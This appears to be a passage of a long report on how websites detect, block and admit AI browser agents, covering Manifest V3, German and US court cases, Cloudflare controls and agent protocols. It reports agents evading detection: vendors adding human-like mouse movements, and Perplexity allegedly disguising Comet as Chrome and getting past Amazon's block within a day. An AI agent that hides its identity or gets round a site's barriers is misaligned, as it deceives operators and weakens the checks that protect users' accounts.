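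Many anti-blocking walls only cover the article, so an extension can remove them. A login wall gives the site operator more control, because the server withholds the article until the user signs in. The operator then knows which account is reading and can limit or close it. The operator has this control whether the user's software filters by list, appearance or meaning.

Some ad blockers have made deals with advertisers. In 2011 Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, began letting through ads that met its standards for size, placement and labelling, and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Raymond Hill, who develops the free blocker uBlock Origin, rejected this arrangement and lets users choose the filter lists and rules.

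### Chrome's Manifest V3

Storey and colleagues assumed that users control their browsers. They acknowledged that a browser maker funded by advertising might not welcome ad blocking, but expected other browser makers to allow it. In November 2018, Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, announced Manifest V3, a new set of rules for Chrome extensions.

Under the previous version, Manifest V2, an extension could inspect each request as it happened and decide whether to cancel it. Under V3, a blocker has to give the browser a list of rules in advance, and the browser applies them. Each extension can have 30,000 of these rules, and all the extensions in a browser share a limit of 330,000. Google said it made the change for security and speed. Extensions that could inspect every request had sometimes turned malicious and stolen users' data. Gamba and colleagues consider the change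 a political choice as well, because it settled what users may block without any public decision.

*Privacy vs. Profit* compared the V2 and V3 versions of four popular blockers on 114 ordinary sites. It found that the V3 versions were not significantly worse at blocking ads or trackers, though they left slightly more empty boxes where ads had been. The average across these sites may hide a larger loss on sites that actively fight blockers, where judging each request as it happens is most useful.

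The study predates Chrome's final removal of V2. On 30 June 2026, Chrome 150 was due to delete the last setting that kept V2 extensions working, according to *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (Tech Times, 2026). *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that month that uBlock Origin had already gone from Chrome's extension store. By August, it was "virtually impossible" to run a V2 extension in Chrome, according to *Chrome's new rules ruined ad blockers* (Grush, 2026). Chrome users can still install uBlock Origin Lite, a reduced version that follows the new rules. In September, the full version also stopped working in Microsoft Edge for Endicott, who moved to Brave, a browser with its own ad blocking (*Microsoft Edge finally killed uBlock Origin for me*, 2026). Firefox still supports the full version.

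Users can therefore keep the stronger tools if they change browsers, much as Storey and colleagues predicted, but most people use Chrome. Manifest V3 also lets extensions read and change the DOM, so it does little to limit how they use language models to rewrite pages. Agents that companies build into their own browsers do not depend on extension rules in the same way, and the vendor decides what they may remove.

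### Axel Springer v. Eyeo

A long-running German case could decide whether altering a page in the browser needs the site operator's permission. Axel Springer, a large publisher, first challenged Adblock Plus under competition law, arguing that it deliberately obstructed the publisher's business and violated the freedom of the press. FSFE (2025), a European free software organisation, recounts that a Hamburg court sided with Eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus, on the ground that users are free to decide whether to block ads. The competition claim finally failed in 2018.

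The publisher then argued that ad blockers infringe copyright because they "change the programming codes of websites", as a spokesman told MediaPost. The Hamburg Regional Court rejected the claim, and the Higher Regional Court did the same in 2023, holding that changing how a site is displayed in the browser does not unlawfully rework its code, according to Heise's *Copyright*. According to eyeo's *German court decision*, the company's own account, the regional court was concerned that under the publisher's argument users would need the site owner's consent even to block pop-ups or switch off JavaScript, the language of most page scripts.

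On 31 July 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the 2023 decision and sent the case back to the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg. According to American Legal Blogger's *German Federal Court refers ad blocker case back to Hamburg* (2025), the dispute now centres on whether the copyright in a site's code covers the DOM and a similar structure built from the page's style rules, both of which the browser creates on the user's computer. The Hamburg court appears not to have ruled again by early December 2026. Storey and colleagues thought a US copyright claim against an ad blocker was unlikely to succeed, because blocking an ad does not seem to copy a work or create a new one based on it.

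A win for Axel Springer could affect much more than ad blockers. User scripts also change the DOM, and a language model that rewrites a manipulative checkout page changes far more of it than a blocker that hides one box. Axel Springer's argument would be harder to use against an agent that only reads the page and answers in its own window, because that agent leaves the DOM unchanged.

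## How sites detect, block and admit agents

A site operator that wants to treat agents differently from people has to recognise them first. It can judge only from the requests that reach its server and what the page's scripts report from the browser.

### How a site recognises software

The simplest clue that a visitor is a bot is the name it sends. Each request includes a line with the browser's name and version, and bots such as ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, put their own names there. Zhao and Berman found in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) that many news publishers have used robots.txt to refuse AI companies' bots by name. But robots.txt only lists the operator's wishes, and a bot can ignore it or send another program's name, so an operator that wants to enforce a rule has to do it at the server.

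A network address is harder to fake, because the server's reply has to reach it. Public records show which company holds each address, so a site can usually tell a home connection from a data centre. Some bot companies publish their addresses, so a site can check whether a request that carries a bot's name comes from that company. However, one address can serve a whole office, and residential proxy companies rent out home connections to people who want to hide where their software runs.

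The page's scripts can also collect a browser fingerprint, a set of details such as screen size, fonts, graphics hardware, language and time zone. Contradictions between these details are often more useful than any single detail. A browser that identifies itself as Chrome on a Windows laptop but has no graphics chip is probably running on a server.

Sites also look for clues in a visitor's behaviour. A person's mouse wanders towards a button, while an agent may click its exact centre without any movement beforehand, then wait several seconds while the model picks the next action. *If you block an AI agent* (Ginzburg, 2026) reports that banks combine these methods, checking the address, the device and browser named in each request, and where a visitor clicked, looked and paused. In October 2026, banks used these traces to find agents already working inside customers' accounts.

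Human-verification tests, or CAPTCHAs, require the visitor to do something that software finds difficult, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Many newer tests run in the background and show a puzzle only when the browser looks suspicious. AI models can now solve many of the puzzles, and an agent can also ask its user to solve one, so passing the test doesn't show that a person will make the clicks that follow.

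### Agents in the user's own browser

Most of these methods work better against browsers that run on the vendor's servers, where thousands of users may share one range of IP addresses and almost identical virtual machines. Once a site has identified the range, it can block all of those users with one rule.

An agent in the user's own browser has the user's home IP address, browser fingerprint and session cookie. Only its behaviour differs from the user's, and only while it is acting. If the user logged in by hand, let the agent fill the basket and then took over to pay, the site would have to judge each action separately. A vendor can also make the agent's behaviour look more human by adding mouse movements and irregular pauses.

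Any method that flags suspicious visitors will also flag some people. In Packer's figures, about one visitor in 300 was an agent once bots were excluded. At that rate, 30,000 visitors would include 100 agents and 29,900 people. A detector that catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people would flag 90 agents and 299 people, so more than three-quarters of those it flagged would be human. Its error rate among people would have to fall to 0.3% for it to flag as many agents as people.

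When a site mistakes a person for a bot, most people just have to solve another puzzle, but some may lose access to a shop or their bank account in the middle of a task. These errors probably affect people who use privacy tools, shared connections or assistive software more often, because their browsers look or behave less like the average one. A disposable session can also look suspicious because it has no history.

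Systems that were not aimed at agents can also block them. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, distinguishes deliberate blocks from those that occur when a site mistakes an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, expects people to face more checks as a result.

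### Signed requests

A site could avoid some of this guesswork if agents proved who sent them. Web Bot Auth, a scheme under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, uses cryptographic signatures for this. The agent's vendor keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key on its own website. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and expires after a short time. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor who copies the vendor's name still cannot produce a valid signature without the private key.

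Other proposals use the same signing method. IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft for identifying agents, ties the signing key to a token sent with the request, so the site can check who sent the request and whether anyone altered it on the way. Visa and the website security company Cloudflare have a Trusted Agent Protocol that proves an agent's identity on each request, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker of agent standards.

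A valid signature identifies the vendor, but it doesn't show that the user approved a purchase or that the agent will behave well. Signing works best for agents that run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can guard the key. If the key is on a user's laptop, other software might extract it and sign its own requests. The vendor could instead sign each request remotely, but then it would learn about every request.

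Vendors also have little reason to identify their agents if sites respond by refusing them. Ginzburg's company, Encore AI, sent test agents to more than 1,500 organisations in 25 industries. The agents identified themselves, read only public pages and never logged in, and 26% of the sites blocked them. An agent that used a customer's password in an ordinary browser might have got through. Ginzburg concludes that current defences "filter for honesty rather than for risk". Encore sells AI agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but vendors do have an incentive not to identify their agents. Amazon's rules, for instance, require agents to identify themselves, which makes them easier to refuse.

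### Cloudflare's three categories

Site operators often leave these decisions to a company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare is one of the largest, with more than 20% of web domains behind its network, so its default settings can affect a large part of the web. On 1 July 2025 it introduced a button for blocking AI bots, aimed at crawlers that collect training data. A year later it replaced the button with separate controls for three kinds of traffic, as Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules*, a post on the company's blog.

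"Search" covers programs that index a site to answer questions about it later. "Training" covers programs that collect material to train models. "Agent" covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time, including both ChatGPT-User and an agent driving Chrome. This category therefore includes both a bot that fetches one article and software that can fill a shopping basket. Cloudflare has a separate label, "Transact", for programs that complete checkouts, but it is not one of the three basic controls.

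Cloudflare customers can block each kind of traffic on every page, block it only on pages with advertisements, which Cloudflare detects automatically, or let it through. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* explains that a block applies to bots the company has verified and to unverified bots that appear to belong in the same category. Customers on the free plan also have these controls, according to Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic*.

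Cloudflare announced new defaults, effective 15 September 2026, that block Agent and Training traffic on pages with advertisements but still allow Search. Lee and Becker treat an advertisement as a sign that the operator wanted a person to see the page. They reason that a search engine is likely to send people there, while an agent may read the page in their place. The defaults probably affect publishers more than shops, since checkout pages seldom carry outside advertising.

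These defaults applied only to domains that joined Cloudflare on or after that date. Existing customers could choose the same settings but did not receive the Agent block automatically. However, a second change could affect them. If a customer blocked Training, Cloudflare would now also block crawlers that serve both search and training, including Google's Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's BingBot, unless the customer had opted out beforehand. An operator that missed the notices therefore risked disappearing from Google's search results, a much larger loss for most sites than visits from a few agents.

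Cloudflare appears not to have published figures on how many sites kept the new defaults or how much traffic the defaults blocked. Agent traffic on the sites that HUMAN Security protects still grew quickly in October, but this is weak evidence of how well the defaults worked, because they covered only some pages on new domains and Muse was spreading at the same time.

Cloudflare also extended the signals that a site can put in robots.txt. A line such as "search=yes, ai-train=no, use=reference" allows indexing, disallows training and limits how much of the content a bot may reuse. At the "immediate" level, a bot may interact with the page but not store or reuse anything, while "reference" allows excerpts with a link back and "full" allows summaries and complete reproduction. Cloudflare began adding "use=reference" for customers who let it manage the file. These signals are still requests,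 but a verified bot that abuses them can lose its verified status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default.

Verification used to be enough to get a bot through Cloudflare's default filters. Now it only makes the bot eligible, and the site operator's settings for that category of bot determine whether it gets in. To qualify, a bot's operator must represent itself honestly and not abuse the access it gets. Many small developers run their agents through a larger company's platform, so Cloudflare has proposed adding a line to each request that names the operator behind it. Lee and Becker acknowledge that such a system may not work for people who cannot risk being identified, and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

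### The refusals of autumn 2026

Amazon blocked Muse on 20 September, twelve days after Meta opened the agent to US users. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse. Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026).

Amazon objected partly because Muse did not identify itself. The company's terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, as Deutscher explains in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf* (2026). Muse could also open a user's account pages and purchase history if the user asked. Amazon saw this as "an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". It said services that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision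 not to take part.

To protect that data, Meta gave each user's Muse its own virtual machine and added a second agent, Sentinel, which reviews purchases and other sensitive actions and keeps card numbers and passwords away from Muse. But Deutscher notes that Meta could still, in principle, read the data in these machines. Meta was testing a version that would make this impossible and planned to release it by the end of the year. That version would answer part of the privacy objection, but not Amazon's demand for a right to refuse.

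Amazon's decision affected other agents besides Muse. Users reported that xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and an agent from the company Instinct could not use its shop either, according to a 17 October report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). The Ninth Circuit had ruled for Perplexity in August, but the ruling did not stop Amazon from blocking agents that break its terms.

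Banks had a stronger security case. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents into customers' accounts because they were too risky for clients and for the bank. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, connects this to recent incidents in which agents broke into computer systems. In one criminal campaign, three agents allegedly breached at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 card records from two of them. Those agents were attacking the organisations, so the incident is weak evidence of how a customer's own assistant would behave. But an assistant that holds a bank password can do anything the customer can, and if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it, any lost money may be hard to recover.

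JPMorgan's refusal is narrower than Dimon's words suggest. The bank rejects agents that log in with a customer's password but still supports open banking, in which a customer lets a service receive account data without giving it the password. Muse already uses Plaid, a company that makes these connections, to show balances, transactions and investments. A JPMorgan customer may therefore be able to ask an agent about their spending but not to have it log in and pay a bill.

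Charles Schwab, a large US broker, has a similar policy. *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the firm blocks agents that try to log in for clients. *划清界限* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, says chief executive Rick Wurster gave two reasons for concern: neither the firm nor the client controls a third party's agent, and nobody has settled who would be responsible for a loss. But Schwab does let outside AI models look up balances and research through a dedicated connection that cannot move money.

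Bank of America also stops outside agents from making transfers, 金融界 reports. According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), four of the largest US financial companies adopted this position within a week. The German bank Scalable Capital is less strict. In August it opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Users can trade through these assistants but must approve each trade, and the assistants cannot make payments or withdrawals.

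Delta Air Lines blocked agents from booking tickets, apparently without a public explanation. Yelp, the local business review site, told TechCrunch in early October that it admits only agents whose companies pay for its data licensing programme. Some users also lost access to Cars.com and Amtrak, the US passenger railway, but it isn't clear whether those companies meant to block agents or their security systems did so by mistake.

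Operators also have a commercial reason to refuse agents. Neely points out that a company that has spent twenty years building a direct relationship with customers does not want another company to answer their questions, keep their data and take part of the profit. Amazon had its own AI shopping assistant when it blocked Meta's. Its privacy concerns may be sincere, but Amazon would gain from the block even if Meta resolved them.

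### Actions instead of pages

An operator can also admit agents through an interface designed for them. On an ordinary page, an agent has to work out which box is the search field and which number is the price. The interface gives it a list of actions, such as "search products" or "add to basket", and specifies the information it must supply for each. When the agent uses an action, it gets a structured reply in which the price is labelled.

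WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, puts this interface inside the web page. The page's script registers actions with the browser, giving each a name, a description and a list of inputs. An agent in the browser can call an action directly, and the script carries it out, much as it would after a click. The user stays logged in and can watch the page change. The name refers to the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. Schwab's connection uses an MCP server, which an AI model can reach without opening a page.

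The shopping protocols also work without the shop's pages. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in 2025. It lets a user buy a product inside a ChatGPT conversation while the shop remains the legal seller, according to AAIF's *How does agentic commerce work*. OpenAI promised that sellers would keep "full control of their payments, systems and customer relationships", according to Payments Dive. In Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Stripe's lawyer Kelsey Velemirovich similarly described an effort to preserve the shop's control over its brand and checkout.

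Google and Shopify, which provides the software for many online shops, developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) with several large retailers. They launched it in January 2026 with Walmart, Etsy and Target, according to RetailWire. An agent and a shop use UCP to find out which functions they both support, and the agent can then read the catalogue. Customers can also link their accounts to keep loyalty benefits. Handa (2026) makes the case for UCP, arguing that building a separate connection between every agent and every shop does not scale because each business has its own systems and rules.

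These protocols deal mainly with shopping. On 6 October 2026, Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer service software, announced a broader one called the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, with partners including Walmart, Stripe and Shopify. It covers how an agent finds a company, gets the customer's permission and carries out a task. Its website presents it as an alternative to the current choice between giving an agent no access and giving it full access with the user's password. For example, a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user logs in, and require the user's approval for a booking.

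A participating company publishes a file called poppy.json at a fixed address on its website. The file specifies how the agent should log in and whether it should use the website, a programming interface or the company's own AI agent. The user normally logs in on the company's page and chooses which permissions to grant. The October draft offered only two permissions, reading and writing. According to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), version 1.0, released on 13 November, lets a company define narrower ones, such as seeing orders, changing orders or editing saved addresses. The company can also mark an action as irreversible.

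The protocol also covers agents that use ordinary pages. The agent's browser proves which approved session it belongs to, and the company sets its own cookie and applies the user's permissions on each page. The company can then recognize the agent without relying on mouse movements. But an agent can still visit in an ordinary browser without using the protocol, so companies still need to detect agents.

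More than 100 companies had signed up as design partners by the release of version 1.0. OpenAI, Visa and Cloudflare joined on 9 October. Two days later, poppy.md noted that Google, Amazon and Anthropic were not on the published lists. Muse now checks every site it visits for a poppy.json file, and Shopify publishes one automatically for all its shops.

Actual use is further behind. PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and the banking service Mercury on 17 November and found that all four files used version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 cannot read. Mercury says customers' agents can check balances and request transfers, subject to the account's approval rules. Turkish Airlines lets agents look up fares and existing bookings, but was still developing a way to complete a purchase inside the conversation. The protocol's system for tying a payment to the user's approval isn't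 ready either.

### Buying earbuds through an interface

A shop could combine Poppy's login and permissions with the checkout in ACP. If the user again asks for wireless earbuds for no more than $50 including delivery, the purchase might proceed like this:

| Step | What the agent sends | What the shop decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the interface | A request for poppy.json | Which actions to offer and which need a login |
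| Searching | "Wireless earbuds", with or without the price limit | Which products and details to return, and in what order |
| Logging in, if a member's discount applies | A request for permission to see the user's membership | Which permissions the user can grant |
| Filling the basket | The product's number, the quantity and the delivery address | The price, delivery options and total |
| Checking the limit | Nothing | Nothing |
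| Paying, once the user agrees | A payment token, which stands in for the card number | Whether to accept the order, refuse it or send the user to its own checkout |
| Checking the delivery | The order number | What the agent can see or change afterwards |

The shop's reply gives the total, including delivery, in a labelled field, so the agent is less likely to miss the delivery charge than on a crowded page. The agent also doesn't have to deal with sliders or pop-ups. The user doesn't have to give the agent a password and can withdraw its access later.

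A shop has more control over what an agent sees if the agent uses an interface instead of the shop's web pages. An agent on the ordinary site can read everything the shop shows to people, ignore the order of the products and sort them by price or rating. Through an interface, the shop could return only ten products, put its own brand first and leave out the reviews, and the agent could sort only what it received. The shop could also offer agents a different price from the one on its website, and an agent that used only the interface wouldn't notice.

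The operator can also choose which vendors' agents to admit. The Personal Agent Protocol website lists this as a benefit for companies, along with a record of each customer's session across the website, programming interface and conversations. A shop might accept only Muse and ChatGPT, which would exclude a user's small or home-made agent. In *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, Neely (2026) also expects most customers to accept the recommended permissions, which gives considerable influence to whoever sets them.

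Even so, the shop cannot rely on its page design, banners or suggested accessories to influence the buyer, and an agent can compare its offer with those of several rivals within seconds. Neely warns that the shop could be left only fulfilling orders while the agent vendor has the relationship with the customer. Scott Benedict, a retail consultant quoted by RetailWire, expects retailers to take part in agents' searches but insist that buyers pay on the retailers' own sites.

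### Whether blocking sends customers to rivals

Neely reports that Meta responded to the blocks by saying that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Ginzburg describes how this could happen without the business noticing. An agent that cannot book on one airline's site may book on another's and never mention the first to the user. A frustrated person might complain, but a blocked agent leaves the business with no record of a lost sale. If the agent remembers the failure, it may go straight to the rival next time. Ginzburg also suggests that vendors train agents on sites where tasks can be completed, so future models may learn to avoid the rest.

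The first of these effects is plausible for goods that many shops sell. Meta has partnered with Walmart, Best Buy, Gap and Sephora, so a Muse user doesn't need Amazon to buy earbuds. The effect on training is more speculative, and Ginzburg doesn't measure lost sales for any of the three effects. Encore found that 94% of sites had no direct way for an agent to connect, which suggests that a business that blocks agents today has few better-prepared rivals. Only 1% let a customer approve an agent for a limited task and withdraw its access afterwards.

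The public also has an interest in access. The digital rights group EFF argues that automated tools help people compare prices and help researchers and journalists investigate companies. If each site operator admits only the agents it has approved, a comparison may omit the shops that would rank lowest. Users might not know which shops their agent could not check.

Operators can reply that the business at risk is still small and that a block is easy to impose and reverse. They can wait for agents that identify themselves and accept limited permissions, and for clearer rules on who pays for a mistake. Neely thinks the blocks may be a bargaining position, especially at Yelp, which admits agents for a fee, but also that the web may split into sites that accept agents and sites that don't. The risk of losing customers also varies between businesses, and banks can probably hold out for longer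 than most shops. An agent can switch shops for a pair of earbuds in a few seconds, but a customer who changes banks because an agent can't log in has to do a good deal of work.

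## Who is legally responsible when an agent visits a site

After its technical barriers failed to keep Comet out, Amazon asked a court to block it. The case, Amazon v. Perplexity, led to the first decision by a US federal appeals court on how anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Comet runs on the user's computer but takes instructions from Perplexity's servers, so the judges had to decide whether the user or Perplexity was visiting Amazon's site.

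### How the dispute reached court

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products did not have permission to use Amazon's shop, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that a Perplexity executive then denied Comet was "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. Amazon also alleged that it put up a barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past it. Amazon said it complained twice to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, in September.

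In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about what they could do in the shop. Perplexity responded in a blog post, accusing Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2025). Amazon sued in a federal court in California on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of secretly entering customers' accounts and passing off automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, 2025).

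### What the anti-hacking law requires

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 US law against unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar California law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, but victims can also sue. Under the part Amazon used, a plaintiff must show that someone intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. A company that sues must usually also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

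Courts have read the CFAA narrowly in recent years. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to search. His department's policy forbade this use, but the Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA. It compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, so a person's reasons for entering a part of the system do not matter. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* cites the Court's warning that a broader reading could criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as breaking a website's terms of service.

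The following year, in hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorisation. Perplexity also argued that the CFAA does not cover public websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This argument applies to Amazon's product pages but not to a customer's order history, which requires a password.

### Power Ventures and the injunction

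Amazon's best precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. It kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission both from the members, who controlled their own data and pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. If the same rule applied to Comet, a customer's consent would not be enough once Amazon had refused.

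Judge Maxine Chesney accepted this argument on 9 March 2026 and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order a court can make before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

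The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start, while considering Perplexity's appeal, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Consent, security and the choice of software

A customer can decide who shops for them, but Amazon argues that it should decide whose software uses its computers because it owns them. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an Amazon spokesperson later made the same argument about Meta's Muse. She compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which she said must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

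Amazon's security argument, in the part of the complaint quoted by Educated Guesswork, is that agents can act inside private accounts, so it needs them to identify themselves to check that they pose no risk to customers. Amazon later told the appeals court that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' rogue actions and unintended consequences, according to MLex (2026). This is a strong argument for requiring identification, because a shop cannot watch for an agent's typical mistakes if it believes a person is clicking. It is a weaker argument for letting Amazon refuse all agents, since Amazon could admit those that identify themselves.

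Amazon also had commercial reasons to object. According to Jones Day, Perplexity argued that Amazon sued to suppress a competing product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' sites. Wu (2026) points out in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that if a site operator's objection were enough to create liability under the CFAA, those retailers could use the same rule against Amazon.

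Perplexity mainly argued that only Comet's users had accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant, Comet's agent, with Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details at checkout without Apple itself visiting the shop's site. The comparison is imperfect because Safari fills in a form the customer has chosen, while a model on Perplexity's servers determines where the Assistant clicks. But the customer still chooses the task, and Amazon does not normally decide which browser its customers use.

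The Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose brief supported Perplexity, is also concerned about other developers whose tools help people use websites in new ways. EFF advises many of them and says the risk of a CFAA claim comes up often, even for those who never visit the sites themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). It urged the court to reject Amazon's broad interpretation of both laws, according to the Knight Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

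At the 11 June hearing, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under a law that long predates AI browser agents, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

### The ruling of 4 August 2026

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction because Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the main steps in the panel's reasoning. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and that word refers to people and organisations. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot break the law, and the one accessing Amazon had to be either the user or Perplexity.

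The law firm ZwillGen explains that the panel followed Van Buren in taking "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Only the user's browser contacted Amazon, so the panel held that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves amount to entering Amazon's servers. The user was therefore the one accessing Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity was committing a crime by helping a customer shop, the customer who asked for that help might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding the crime. The judges did not think Congress intended an anti-hacking law to reach that far.

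On the California claim, the panel again found that the relevant person was the user, even though California's law also covers a person who causes someone else's access. This part of the ruling seems less secure, because a company that sends a browser its instructions could be said to cause the visits that follow.

A court must also weigh how an injunction would affect both sides and the public. The panel found that this one "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

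The panel left in place the Power Ventures rule that a company needs permission from both the user and the site, but the rule applies only after the plaintiff shows that the company accessed the site. The panel reasoned that the judges in Power Ventures had assumed Power was accessing Facebook and had mostly analysed whether it had authorisation. Power had also directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook's site. Since Amazon was unlikely to show access, the panel did not consider authorisation.

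The judges also considered Meta v. BrandTotal, in which the court found that a browser extension was not accessing Meta's servers when it collected data Meta had already sent to users' computers. Ropes & Gray notes that the Assistant does more than BrandTotal's extension, which only collected data, but that the panel found the lack of direct contact between the companies' servers decisive in both cases.

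Legal responsibility must depend on more than which machine contacts the site directly. A criminal who takes over a stranger's laptop and uses it to enter a bank's systems has accessed the bank, even though the bank's servers receive requests only from the laptop. With Comet, by contrast, the laptop's owner asked for the visit. The panel's conclusion therefore also depends on the user's directions to the Assistant, though the panel gives more weight to which machine sent the requests.

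### After the ruling

In August Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. According to MLex, Amazon argued that the panel had not deferred to Chesney's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The lawsuit continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse. Constantin reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This could affect the CFAA claim too, because the August ruling rests on the evidence then available about how Comet works. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly,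 it could argue that the ruling no longer applied. The district court appears not to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026, and there is no sign that Amazon has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Contract and other claims

The panel said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove "access" on the existing evidence, and did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law. The ruling binds only federal courts in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. It does not affect the German case between Axel Springer and Eyeo, which concerns changes to a page after it has reached the user.

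In a footnote, the judges added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A company can lose access for breaking such terms even if it wins the argument over hacking. hiQ won its CFAA argument on appeal, but the district court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

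But a contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and Amazon's customers are the ones who agreed to its terms. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity also accepted them, perhaps by opening its own accounts, or that it wrongly encouraged customers to break them.

Amazon could also claim unfair competition or trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case Amazon's servers. California courts generally require a plaintiff to show that the interference harmed its computers or how they worked. Harm would be difficult for Amazon to show if an agent loaded about as many pages as a person would, but easier if many agents slowed the site down.

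Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, compares Amazon's case against Perplexity with Ticketmaster v. RMG from 2007. In Goldman's reading, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy up scarce tickets, and it routed their requests through its own network addresses to help them avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal grounds. Goldman asks whether, under the reasoning in the Perplexity ruling, Ticketmaster could have sued only the brokers, or whether Amazon could still win against Perplexity on other grounds. He expects courts to look more closely at what each vendor does for its users, which could produce inconsistent results and make lawsuits expensive to defend.

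### Agents on the vendor's servers

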